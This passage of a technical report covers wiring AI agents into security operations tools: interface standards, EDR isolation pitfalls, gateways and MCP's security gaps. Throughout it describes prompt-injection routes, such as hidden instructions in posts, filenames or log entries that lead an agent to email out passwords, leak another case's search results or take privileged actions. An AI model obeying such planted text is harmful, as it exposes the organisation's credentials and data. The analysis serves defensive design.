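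Probability accounts for nearly all of that rise. If seven agents each fail independently with probability 0.24, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85. If the controller required four of the seven to agree, the chance of failure would fall to about 0.06 under the same assumption. The real benefit of requiring agreement would probably be smaller, because agents that read the same hostile text may fail together. Both rules would give the same boundary count.

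The added controls in that experiment lowered the probability of compromise by only 0.10 and raised the median delay from 420 to 468 milliseconds, so a simple policy check can be fast. AgenticCyOps also requires several agents to agree on some actions. That would probably take longer, and nobody has shown whether it would be fast enough during a ransomware outbreak.

### Counting routes from input to action

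A SOC can also count the routes by which an outsider's text could lead to a change in one of its systems. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls the two ends of a route the source and the sink. The source is a tool call whose output may carry an attacker's data, and the sink is a tool call that can have side effects, such as altering a file or sending data out.

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace which sources lead to which sinks by reading the code. But *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that established tracing programs treat a language model's output as opaque and lose any flow that passes through it. Searching tool calls for copied text also misses some attacks. The test cases in *Ghost in the Agent* include attacks that change which action the agent takes without any of the attacker's words appearing in the tool call. It is therefore safest to assume that any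 text the model reads can influence any action it can take.

The six-tool agent has four inputs that outsiders can write to and four state-changing actions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 routes from an input to an action. At least one kind of route has a precedent outside security work. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes how Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs compromised Cursor, a coding agent, through its connection to the ticketing system Jira.

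Permanently deleting a message and closing an unreviewed alert are at the top level of the earlier scale, where a person decides every time. If the company removes both permissions from the agent, 4 × 2 = 8 routes remain. The boundary count does not change, because the agent still reads the mail gateway and the ticketing system. The table compares the two counts. Each tool has one boundary for its requests and one for its responses.

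| Change to the six-tool agent | Boundaries | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 |
| Remove message deletion and alert closing | 12 | 8 |
| Disconnect the threat feed | 10 | 16 |
| Add a tool that carries outsiders' text and allows one new action | 14 | 25 |

The boundary count measures how many connections somebody must check and maintain, while the route count indicates how much an attacker might do with them and how quickly that grows as tools are added. The new tool in the last row adds nine routes, because its text could trigger any existing action and any existing text could trigger its action.

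Counting the routes in AgenticCyOps gives a much less favourable result than 72%. Dividing up the tools lengthens the routes but does not remove them. The four handoffs form a loop, so text that enters through Monitor can still influence Admin's actions if it passes the checks along the way.

Path length still matters, and Dehghantanha proposes measuring it by privilege-escalation distance, the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action. In the flat system this distance is two, with one arrow into an agent and one out to the identity system. In AgenticCyOps, text in an alert has to cross four arrows, through Monitor, Analyze and Admin, to reach a privileged action, and each handoff is another chance to catch a malicious instruction. But Admin also reads the results of its own antivirus tool. If those results include the names of infected files, an attacker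 can put an instruction in a filename, and the distance is two again.

The six-tool company could keep all four actions and still halve the routes, from 16 to eight, by using two separate agents. One would read mail and tickets, delete messages and close alerts. The other would read logs and EDR activity, isolate hosts and disable accounts. Each would have 2 × 2 = 4 routes. If the mail agent's notes reached the other agent, the total would rise to 12, and if notes passed both ways it would return to 16. Without shared notes, though, neither agent could compare an email with activity on a laptop, which is one of the main reasons to connect an agent at all.

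### Routes that leak data

Counting only the actions that change a system's state misses data theft. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses three ordinary tools, each working as its maker intended. A user asks an agent for recent social media posts about a conference, and one post contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, opens a local settings file that holds passwords for other services, and emails the contents to the attacker. The researchers examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 1,062 of the tools (8.7%), spread across 27.2% of the servers, could be used in such an attack.

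The six-tool agent could leak data this way through its threat feed, which the report's first table lists as having no state-changing action. To look up a domain, the agent sends it to an outside supplier. If the connector accepts any text as a domain, a hostile email could lead the agent to put part of an employee's message into the lookup. Whether an attacker could read that text depends on what the supplier does with its queries. Including this outward path raises the count from 16 routes to 20. The company could prevent most of this leakage by having the connector accept only domains that already appear in the alert or the logs.

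Six tools have 64 possible subsets and 16 have 65,536, so nobody in a larger SOC could check every combination by hand. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, released an early version of a scanner that automates part of the work. It maps the possible sequences of tool calls, labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, and then scores the dangerous sequences. The announcement doesn't include figures for how many dangerous sequences the scanner misses, so a SOC should compare its results with a map drawn by people who know the tools.

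## Choosing interfaces when security tools share no common standard

Each arrow on the company's map is also software that somebody has to write, or buy and check. How much work that takes depends on what the two connected products already have in common. Two products can both accept web requests and return labelled data, yet their "isolate" commands can do different things to a laptop.

### What an interface standard can settle

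An interface standard can specify how messages travel, how data is laid out, what an action means, who may request it, and what each side records. Most standards cover only some of these.

Agreeing on how messages travel means agreeing on the network protocol, which tool starts the exchange, and what happens if the connection drops. Suppose the SIEM waits for other programs to ask for new alerts, while the ticketing system waits for other programs to send them. An engineer must then write a small program that fetches alerts from the SIEM and delivers them to the ticketing system. If that program crashes overnight, no tickets arrive, and the agent can't tell this from a night without alerts.

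Data layout covers field names, units and formats. If the identity system records times in UTC and the mail gateway uses British Summer Time, a login recorded at 09:00 and an email recorded at 10:00 happened at the same moment. An agent that compares the recorded times directly would place the login an hour before the email, and might wrongly rule out the email as the cause.

What an action does is harder to determine because tools often use the same name for different actions. The agent receives a success reply whether "disable account" ends every open session or only blocks new sign-ins. In the second case, an intruder who has already signed in can keep working.

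Security tools have no shared way to express who may make requests, so each uses its own keys and roles. The quickest way to connect an agent is usually a static API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it, and that it usually gives access to far more of the tool than the task needs.

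When something goes wrong, investigators need logs that show what the agent did and for which case. If the EDR logs the connector's name, the mail gateway logs "API user" and neither logs a case number, an investigator can only match the agent's actions to a case by comparing timestamps. That gets difficult when the agent is working on twenty cases at once.

### Standards for events and threat information

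The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common layout for security events. Amazon, Splunk and other companies launched it in 2022 and moved it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in 2024. It sorts events into classes, such as authentication, and fixes the field names and codes for each class. A failed login carries the same failure code whichever product reported it, so an analyst can write one search for several products' logs. OCSF also has event classes that cover part of the record-keeping for responses, but it has no way to trigger a response.

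Amazon's Security Lake, a log storage service, stores its data in OCSF, and many security products can export to it. But OCSF is far from universal, and Microsoft, Elastic and Splunk all maintain their own layouts. Many OCSF fields are also optional, and a product can put whatever doesn't fit into a catch-all field, so two valid records of the same login may differ. An engineer should check that the fields the agent depends on contain data.

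STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) does a similar job for threat information. A STIX indicator describes what to look for, such as a domain or a file's fingerprint, and includes the date from which it is valid and sometimes an expiry date. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the companion protocol for delivering this information over the web. A TAXII server groups the information into collections and reports to each client which ones it may read or add to, so TAXII partly covers access permissions as well as delivery.

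The current versions of STIX and TAXII became full standards in 2021 and are widely used. MITRE publishes its ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods in STIX, and SIEMs such as Microsoft Sentinel can load TAXII feeds directly. The six-tool company's threat feed is therefore probably its easiest tool to replace. STIX can also attach a recommended response to a threat, but in the current version this is mostly text for a person to read. An agent would have to interpret the text and choose its own tool call, and a careless or dishonest supplier could influence that choice through the text.

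### Standards for commands, procedures and agents

OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is the closest thing to a common language for response actions. It began in a forum run with the US National Security Agency and moved in 2017 to OASIS, the standards body that also publishes STIX and TAXII. A command combines an action, such as "deny", with a target, such as a network address. A separate document called an actuator profile specifies which actions and targets apply to one kind of tool and what they do.

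The profile for basic firewalls shows how much detail a common standard has to define. A "deny" command can specify the direction of the traffic, whether the firewall drops it silently or notifies the sender, and whether the rule survives a restart. If two firewalls differed only on the last point, the difference would appear only after a restart.

OpenC2 also distinguishes between receiving a command and completing it. Under the OASIS definitions, a response may acknowledge a command or return its status. A command can also carry a duration, which would suit the four-hour isolation suggested earlier. The language leaves authentication largely to the protocol that carries it. OASIS also treats detection, analysis and the choice of action as out of scope, and the draft of OpenC2's second version calls such a language "necessary but insufficient" for a coordinated response.

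CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for whole playbooks, including their steps, branches and loops. A SOC could in principle write a playbook once and run it in any SOAR product that reads the format. The first version, published in January 2021, let playbooks include OpenC2 commands, according to OpenC2's news page. Whoever writes a playbook can sign it to show that nobody has altered it since, but the effect of each step still depends on how each tool handles the commands. CACAO has working open-source software and has been demonstrated publicly, including in April 2024, when a playbook ran a series of threat hunts. The main commercial SOAR products still use their own playbook formats.

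A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for messages between agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, when more than 100 companies backed it. Each agent publishes a "card" listing its skills and how to log in to it. Another agent can send it a task and follow the task's progress through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". This would suit the handoffs in AgenticCyOps, where Monitor passes a case to Analyze. But A2A does not define any security actions, so if Analyze asks Admin to "contain the threat" and the reply is "completed", the protocol doesn't specify what Admin contained.

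| Standard | How messages travel | Data layout | Meaning of an action | Who may ask | What is recorded | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCSF | No | Security events | No | No | Partly, as event records | Common and growing |
| STIX and TAXII | Yes (TAXII) | Threat information (STIX) | No | Partly (TAXII) | No | Widespread |
| OpenC2 | Yes | Commands and replies | Yes, where a profile exists | Left to the carrying protocol | Replies only | Mostly trials |
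| CACAO | No | Playbooks | Order of steps only | Partly, through signatures | No | Trials and open-source tools |
| A2A | Yes | Tasks and messages | Task states only | Partly, through the agent's card | No | General-purpose agents |

The Model Context Protocol covers some of the same functions as A2A, but between an agent and a tool. Both leave the tool's builder to define what an action means.

The standards in the table that spread describe security data, while those for issuing commands mostly stayed in trials. An agent that only reads data can therefore benefit from OCSF and STIX today, but one that takes action still depends on each vendor's own commands.

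### Why OpenC2 did not spread

OpenC2 had a promising start. OASIS lists Cisco, FireEye, IBM, McAfee and Tanium among the organisations named in the 2017 launch announcement, along with the SOAR makers Phantom and Swimlane. In January 2020, 28 organisations met for two days to test whether their implementations worked together, and OASIS called the event very successful.

Work on the specifications then slowed. A draft of version 2.0 of the language specification, with some changes that would break existing software, came out in November 2022, but the November 2019 version was still the current one on the committee's page in early 2026. The only approved profile listed there is for packet filtering, the basic firewall function. A profile for threat hunting reached its second draft in February 2024, and endpoint response has a repository for developing a profile but no approved specification.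 A SOC that wanted to isolate a laptop through OpenC2 therefore had no approved definition that it could ask its EDR vendor to support.

OASIS gives no reasons for the limited uptake, but some are easy to infer. A vendor gains little by supporting a command language that its customers' other products don't support, and customers can't demand it from products that have no profile. SOAR makers also sold hundreds of ready-made connectors, which gave customers less reason to push for a standard. Vendors compete on what their response functions can do, and a common command tends to cover only what every product shares. Event data was much easier to standardize because one company can convert its logs to OCSF and benefit without waiting for others.

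The original problem with custom integrations remains. They are expensive to build and maintain, and an organisation has to rework them whenever it replaces a tool or a vendor updates an interface. Vasileios Mavroeidis, a member of the OpenC2 committee, described this problem in an abstract for a conference talk, reproduced on OpenC2's news page.

Language models may have weakened the case for common formats, since an agent can read a vendor's documentation and work out that "contain" in one product corresponds to "disconnect" in another. This helps more with names and layouts than with exactly what a command does, because documentation often omits what happens when a command arrives twice or the target laptop is asleep, and the agent would have to guess.

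### Where NIST's work stands

The main US government effort is NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February. It has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security testing. The plan does not include a common set of commands for security tools.

The most visible progress is on controlling who may make requests. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked which standards exist for managing agents' identities and access, how they might need to change, and how much support respondents saw for MCP. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*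 (2026).

By mid-November 2026, NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub but was still deciding what the project should cover. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE asks whether a demonstration or some other output would be most useful. A draft project description is still to come. (Recent US government documents use SI, short for "super intelligence", where earlier ones used AI.) NIST has also started a blog series, whose second post is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

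NIST's August post suggests that much of this work will build on existing identity standards. OAuth 2.0, a widely used way to give a program limited access, can already issue short-lived credentials for one tool. Its Rich Authorization Requests extension allows finer permissions than the usual broad categories, and AuthZEN provides a common interface for asking a separate policy program whether to allow a request. A tool could use all three to establish that an agent may isolate a particular laptop, but that would not define what "isolate" means.

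A SOC connecting an agent now should not wait for a common standard. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lists immature security standards as one reason agents are hard to protect, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Until the standards mature, the agencies want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and prioritise reversibility over efficiency.

### Isolating one laptop through three products

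Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, CrowdStrike Falcon and SentinelOne, three widely used EDR products, can all cut a computer off the network at another program's request, but they share no common command for doing so. All three accept the request over the web in the same general data format, so transport causes engineers little trouble.

| | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | CrowdStrike Falcon | SentinelOne |
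|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the action | Isolate | Contain | Disconnect |
| How the request identifies the laptop | Defender's device ID | Falcon's agent ID | A filter, which can be an agent ID or a broader condition |
| Permission needed | Isolate machines | Write access to hosts | A role that allows disconnecting endpoints |
| If the command is sent twice | Returns the pending action, or an error that one is in progress | The connector should read the host's status before repeating | The filter runs again and may match different machines |
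| First reply | A record of the action, usually pending | Request accepted | Number of machines affected |
| Evidence of completion | Action status "succeeded" | Host status "contained" | Network status "disconnected" |

None of the three products uses the name on a laptop's sticker as its main identifier. The connector has to translate a hostname, or an internal address from the SIEM, into the product's own ID, and it can choose the wrong ID. SentinelOne's filter adds another risk because it can match part of a computer's name. A filter for names containing "ACC-1" would also match ACC-10 to ACC-19, so a request meant to disconnect one laptop could disconnect eleven.

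The permissions differ even more than the names. Defender has a specific permission for isolating and releasing machines. Falcon's write access to hosts is much broader. A program with that access can contain a host, release it, or hide it from the console, which stops Falcon from reporting new detections for that host. An attacker who took over an agent with this permission could hide a computer. If the vendor doesn't offer a narrower permission, the company's connector should expose only the containment function and keep the credential away from the model.

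Retrying a command to isolate a laptop can cause problems even though the command is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as sending it once. Connectors often retry automatically when the network loses a reply. Suppose a connector sends the command at 10:00, gets no reply and queues a retry, although the command worked. An analyst clears the laptop and reconnects it at 10:20, and the retry then isolates it again. Retries can also use up the company's limit of five isolations an hour if the connector counts requests rather than laptops.

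### When the ticket is wrong

Suppose the agent asks the EDR to isolate the accountant's laptop, receives a reply that the request was accepted, and writes "laptop isolated" in the ticket. The laptop may still be online, because the EDR has only recorded an instruction, which takes effect when the software on the laptop collects it.

Normally that takes seconds. If the laptop is switched off, it may take days, which does little harm as long as somebody notices that the action is still pending. An attacker can also cause the delay. EDRSilencer, a publicly available tool, blocks the outgoing traffic of many EDR products but leaves the computer's other connections working. The laptop can then keep sending data to the attacker while its EDR software can't retrieve the isolation command.

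A stale record has a similar effect. If a technician reinstalled the laptop last month, the EDR may hold two entries under one hostname. If the agent picks the old one, the command stays queued for an installation that no longer exists.

An agent can have the wrong machine isolated even when every status it can check looks right. Company networks often reassign internal addresses, so the address that contacted the attacker's domain at 09:00 may belong to a colleague's laptop by 14:00. If the agent looks up the current owner, the EDR isolates the colleague's laptop and correctly reports that it has done so.

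Even after the right machine has been isolated, it can still make some connections. All three products keep a connection to the vendor's service open so that the laptop can be released remotely. Defender also has a selective mode that can leave Outlook and Teams working, and Falcon lets a customer list addresses that contained hosts may still reach. An agent that assumes an isolated machine cannot communicate could leave an intruder with access to the accountant's mail.

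A connector can catch most of these errors if it does more than pass on the vendor's first reply:

1. Look up the laptop's ID for the time of the suspicious activity, check when the EDR last heard from that device, and stop if more than one record matches.
2. Read the laptop's current state, and do nothing if it is already isolated or waiting.
3. Send the command for that single ID and save the reference number if the product returns one.
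4. Check the state every few seconds until it is final, or until a deadline such as five minutes, then alert an analyst.
5. Look for new connections from the laptop in a source other than the EDR, such as the company's firewall logs. This won't work for a laptop on somebody's home network.
6. Return "requested", "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown" to the agent, along with any exceptions in force, and never a bare "success".

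An engineer can write the sequence as ordinary code, so the model doesn't need to reason about it. The engineer can test the code on a spare laptop, including with the network cable unplugged, but has to write and test it again for each EDR product because the states and identifiers differ.

### Thirty-six connectors or fifteen adapters

If a large SOC has three agent products and 12 tools, and every agent needs every tool, it must maintain 3 × 12 = 36 connectors. With a common interface, each agent product and each tool needs only one adapter to translate between its own format and the shared one, so the total falls to 3 + 12 = 15. Adding another tool then takes one adapter instead of three connectors, and adding another agent takes one instead of 12.

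The saving depends on the number of agents and tools and on how many of them support the common interface. The company in the example has one agent and six tools, so it would need six connectors or seven adapters. A common interface would slightly increase its work unless the vendors supplied the adapters. With two agents, it would need 12 connectors or eight adapters. Partial adoption also reduces the saving. If only eight of the large SOC's 12 tools supported the common interface, the SOC would need 11 adapters for its three agents and those eight tools, plus 3 × 4 = 12 custom connectors for the other tools. It would have 23 pieces of software and two integration methods to maintain.

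The arithmetic also depends on the common interface specifying all five parts. If it specifies only transport and layout, someone still has to find out what "isolate" does in each product and write the checks above.

Each custom connector adds a credential as well as code, and somebody must store, renew and eventually revoke that credential. If the large SOC renews 36 credentials every three months, that is 144 renewals a year, or nearly three a week. A common interface alone does not reduce this number, because each agent should still have its own identity at each tool.

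Each connector also has its own settings to get right, including how often it retries and what it logs. Somebody has to review its code and any outside packages it uses, both at the start and after every change. Coding agents have made the first version much less work to write, but somebody who knows the EDR still has to check that the retry logic can't isolate the wrong laptop.

Making tools easier to connect also creates a security risk. An engineer who can add a tool in an afternoon will probably add more of them, which creates more ways for text written by outsiders to influence what the agent does. A standard makes connectors easier to build and check, but it doesn't show whether a given connection is worth having.

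### Platform, separate connectors or gateway

Without a common standard, a SOC can buy most of its tools from one vendor, build or buy a connector for each tool, or send every call through a gateway.

Buying tools from a single vendor removes many of the differences between them. Microsoft, for example, sells a SIEM, an EDR, an identity system and mail filtering that share accounts and device records. If the six-tool company bought all four, it would only have to connect the ticketing system and the threat feed separately, and the agent would be less likely to confuse two laptops. However, one stolen administrator's account could then reach most of the security tools, and one fault at the vendor could stop both detection and response, a risk the CrowdStrike outage showed with a single product. The vendor also decides which functions its agent can call and how finely a customer can limit them.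 It is hard to justify replacing an adequate SIEM just to make an agent easier to connect.

Separate connectors let the company keep the tools it has and give each connection an account with narrow permissions. A flaw in the ticketing connector then exposes only the ticketing system. However, separate connectors are weak at enforcing rules that span several tools. If the company uses one EDR for laptops and another for a subsidiary, and each connector enforces the limit of five isolations an hour, the agent can isolate ten machines an hour even though neither connector is faulty.

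A gateway is a program that sits between the agents and the tools. When an agent sends a request, the gateway checks whether that agent may call that function on that target. It then applies any limits or approval rules, adds the tool's credential, forwards the request and records the result. The agents never hold the tools' credentials. In the large SOC, three credentials for the agents and 12 for the tools would replace 36, which would cut renewals from 144 to 60 a year. The hourly cap would apply across all EDRs, and each product's check that an isolation has completed would exist in only one place.

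The gateway also becomes the most valuable target in the SOC, because whoever controls it can use every credential it holds. Like the Host in AgenticCyOps, it is a single point of failure. The joint guidance's warning that each component widens the attack surface also applies to safeguards like the gateway. If the gateway uses one powerful account for all agents, it can become a confused deputy, and the tools' own logs will show only the gateway's name. The gateway should therefore pass on the agent's identity and the case number to every tool that can record them.

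A gateway is also useless if the agent can bypass it. If an engineer gives the agent a direct EDR key during testing and forgets to revoke it, the agent can use the EDR with no cap and no approval rule. A gateway that checks only whether a request is well formed will forward a well-formed request to isolate the payroll server. Delay is a weaker objection to gateways, at least for simple checks, because the controls Jamshidi and colleagues tested added very little.

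The six-tool company should use both separate connectors and a gateway. Its agent can search the SIEM and read the other tools through separate read-only connectors, since a gateway would add little there beyond a shared log. The company should send state-changing actions through a gateway, and its SOAR software may already be a suitable one. The agent would call a SOAR playbook named "isolate one laptop" with a device ID and a case number, and would have no account that could isolate anything directly. The playbook would apply the hourly cap, perform the checks and report the laptop's final state.

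This arrangement also preserves the rule that a second analyst must approve every account closure, because the request passes through the software that enforces it. The SOAR must still treat the device ID and the reason as untrusted input, since hostile text may have influenced both. Analysts need a way to isolate a laptop manually when the SOAR is down, using accounts that the agent cannot access.

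A larger SOC with several agents has a stronger case for a dedicated gateway that handles reading data as well as taking action. Whichever arrangement it chooses, it can reduce integration work by asking vendors, before buying its next EDR, for a permission that covers only isolation, a reference number for every action, a documented response to repeated commands and an export of the action log in OCSF. Vendors can provide all four without first agreeing on a common command.

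## What the Model Context Protocol settles and what it leaves to the installer

A vendor whose product has no common response command can often supply an MCP server, a program that makes the product's functions available to agents. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 and has since given it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in July that the protocol's main software libraries get nearly half a billion downloads a month. Automated builds probably account for many of those downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users.

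MCP specifies the transport and format of messages but not the meaning of actions, and it only partly covers permissions and records. The installer, the engineer who connects the tool, has to settle the rest.

### One SIEM query, step by step

Suppose the agent needs to find out which computers contacted the domain in the accountant's email. The host is the application that runs the agent, including its model. A client inside the host handles the connection to one MCP server, which turns the client's requests into searches the SIEM can run. If each of the company's six tools has its own server, the host runs six clients.

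Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the messages. Applied to this query, they work as follows:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. One entry might be "search_logs", which takes a query, a start time and an end time.
2. The host adds the descriptions to the model's input. The model picks "search_logs" and fills in the domain and the past seven days.
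3. The host decides whether to let the call through. It may apply a rule or ask an analyst.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments. The request also carries the protocol version and, if the server requires a login, an access token.
5. The server checks the token and the arguments, then runs the search with its own SIEM account. It returns the matching records, or an error that the model can correct, such as a date in the wrong format.
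6. The host adds the records to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step.

The server can also reply that it needs more information. If the model requests a year of logs, for example, the server might require an analyst to confirm such a large search. The client asks the analyst, then resends the original call with the answer attached.

Outsiders can influence two of these steps. The server's author wrote the tool descriptions in step 1, and an attacker may have written parts of the records in step 6. MCP requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but a SIEM server cannot remove an attacker's text from a log without destroying evidence.

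Several security vendors document their own MCP servers. Microsoft hosts one for its SIEM, Sentinel, and the server can find the right log table and search it. Splunk offers one as an add-on to its SIEM. Google has published open-source servers for its SIEM, SOAR and threat intelligence products, and CrowdStrike has published one for Falcon. SentinelOne's open-source server is read-only. All of these servers first appeared in 2025, before the current version of the protocol. None of the adopters quoted in the July release post discusses a server for a SIEM or an EDR, so a SOC should ask its vendors which version they support.

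### The NSA's criticisms and the July revision

The US National Security Agency (NSA) information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) calls MCP the "de facto standard" for communication between AI services and warns that its adoption has outpaced its security model. The NSA worked from the specification of 25 November 2025, which the maintainers replaced with the protocol's fifth version on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Both versions use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer can set aside, and much of what the NSA asked for is still only a "SHOULD".

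#### Sessions and unprompted requests

The biggest change in July made the protocol stateless. Under the November version, a client and a server could open with a handshake, and the server then issued a session ID that every later request had to carry. An attacker who obtained the ID could impersonate the client, which was one of the NSA's concerns. The July version has no handshake or session ID. Each request is independent, so any copy of the server can answer it. The maintainers made the change mainly so that large services could spread their traffic over many machines, but it also removes the risk of a stolen session ID.

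The NSA also objected that MCP lets a server ask the client to do things, which reverses the usual arrangement. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained when it published the release candidate in May that servers may now do this only while working on a request from that client. A server can therefore no longer show an analyst an approval prompt when the client has no request in progress.

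#### Who may make a request

Authorisation is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends its login procedure for servers reached over the web. Local servers, which the host starts on its own machine, should take their credentials from that machine's settings instead. A server can therefore comply with the protocol without checking anyone's identity. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April. The count does not show how many would have responded to requests from unauthenticated users.

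Stricter rules now apply when a server does use authorisation. If a reply names the login service, the client must compare that name with the one it recorded beforehand. This stops an attacker who runs one login service from collecting codes issued by another. Some useful rules predate the NSA's sheet. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, points out that clients have had to name the server a token is for since June 2025, and that many implementations still don't.

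The NSA also complained that MCP had no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, and that many servers did not distinguish reading from deleting. The protocol relies instead on scopes, which are named permissions attached to a token. A server should refuse a call that lacks the right scope and name the scope it needs. It may also show each caller only the tools its scopes allow, so a SIEM server could hide a "delete_logs" tool from the triage agent. But each vendor defines its own scopes, so a server could follow the protocol with a single "full_access" scope, leaving the installer no narrower scope to grant.

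The rule for choosing scopes can also work against least privilege. Under the protocol's rule, if a server does not specify which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that the login service and the user can decide what to grant. An agent handling alerts unattended has no user to reduce the scopes requested. The installer should configure the login service in advance to limit the agent's scopes and refuse requests for more.

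Companies can manage some of this centrally through Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension released in June. It lets the company's identity system grant access to approved servers (Raj, 2026, *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*).

#### Tokens and repeated commands

The NSA found no binding rules on how long a token lasts or how to revoke one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime and has no rule on revocation. It does require login services to replace a refresh token, which a client uses to get new access tokens, each time a public client uses one. Public clients are those that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on a laptop. An agent on a well-protected server is usually not a public client, so the requirement does not cover it.

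According to the sheet, MCP also does not guarantee that repeating a command is harmless. This matters more with July's version, which removes the mechanism for resuming a reply after the connection breaks, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. A client that still needs the result has to send a new request with a new ID. An EDR server that receives "isolate" twice cannot determine from the request IDs whether the second is a retry or a new decision. The company's connector therefore needs to assign each isolation a reference number and repeat that number on every retry.

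#### Tools that change after approval

An analyst may approve a SIEM server because it only searches logs. If the vendor later adds a tool that deletes old records, the agent can find it the next time the client fetches the tool list. The NSA warned that such changes often take effect without fresh consent, and the July version of the protocol still permits this. Servers should notify clients that have subscribed to changes, and each list now has an expiry time that indicates when the client should fetch it again, but neither measure requires anyone to ask the analyst again. The protocol still recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, using the same wording as the November specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

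The new version narrows the problem by forbidding a server to vary its list of tools between connections, although the list may differ between callers with different permissions. A server that follows this rule cannot show different lists to a reviewer and an agent who log in with the same permissions.

The host or a gateway can save a copy of each approved tool definition and block a tool whose definition changes. This catches new tools and altered descriptions, but it doesn't detect a change in the server's behavior if the definition stays the same, such as when "search_logs" starts sending every query to a third party.

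#### Logs and differing behaviour

The NSA complained that MCP leaves audit logs to whoever builds the software, and that many builders keep none. In July the maintainers deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which only carried messages from server to client, mostly for debugging, and was never an audit trail. They recommend replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what software does.

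The revision also standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace ID. If every product keeps the ID, an investigator can follow one call from the agent through the MCP server to the SIEM without matching timestamps. But products are not required to keep it, and the protocol only recommends that clients log tool use for audit. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), an article from a network security vendor, lists audit, agent identity and delegation as still outside the specification.

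The agency's complaint about inconsistent behaviour covers two problems. One is that developers implement the protocol differently. The maintainers now require a test for each new standard feature before it becomes final, and they score the official libraries against the tests. Small differences can still cause trouble. A client written from the May announcement of the release candidate could miss a server's request for confirmation, because the announcement spelled one type of reply "inputRequired" and the final specification uses "input_required".

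The other problem is that models interpret the same context differently. In the NSA's example, one AI travel agent connects a request to an earlier email about a holiday, while another treats the request as new. Testing message formats cannot remove this difference.

| NSA criticism | What the July revision does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can steal session IDs | Removes sessions | Fixed, but servers that need memory must protect it themselves |
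| Servers make requests of clients | Allows this only during a client's own request | Largely fixed |
| Authorisation is optional | Keeps it optional, with stricter checks where a server uses it | Remains |
| No exchange of role-based permissions | Clarifies how to request scopes, but defines no common roles | Moved to the installer and vendor |
| Token expiry and revocation are unspecified | Recommends short-lived tokens, with no rule on revocation | Remains |
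| Repeating a command may not be harmless | Removes resumption, so clients resend with a new ID | Moved to the server's builder |
| Weak logging duties | Deprecates Logging and names common trace fields | Moved to the installer |
| Implementations behave differently | Requires tests for new standard features | Partly fixed |
| Tools can change without fresh consent | Adds expiry times to tool lists | Remains |

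An installer who read the NSA's sheet in May should therefore still follow most of its advice. Three of the agency's recommendations matter particularly to a SOC: filtering outgoing connections from MCP servers, recording the exact parameters of every call, and scanning the network for unapproved servers.

### Whether the revision creates new exposures

MCP servers still need to keep state between calls, even though the protocol no longer has sessions. If a SIEM search takes ten minutes, the server has to match the agent's later request for results to the search it started. Servers now do this with a handle, a string such as "search-4821", which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. Unlike the old session ID, the handle is part of the model's input, so it can end up in a ticket or a shared transcript.

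Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, argues that anyone who can read or plant a handle could gain access through it. Kale makes the same argument and calls the handle "a valid credential". This is true of a badly built server, but the specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", and the official security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. The guidance also recommends random handles that the server ties to one user. The argument is much stronger for servers with no login, because the handle is the only thing they can check, as the specification acknowledges.

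Even a correct check can let data leak between cases in a SOC, because one agent usually handles many cases under one account. Suppose a hostile log entry in a phishing case contains an instruction to fetch the results of "search-4821", which belongs to a confidential inquiry into an employee. The agent's account started that search, so the server returns the results and the agent copies them into the wrong ticket. The attacker would have to learn or guess the handle first. The server can prevent this leak by tying each handle to a case number as well as an account, with the host supplying the case number so that the model cannot change it. Ticket numbers allowed the same mistake before July, but the revision has made it more common.

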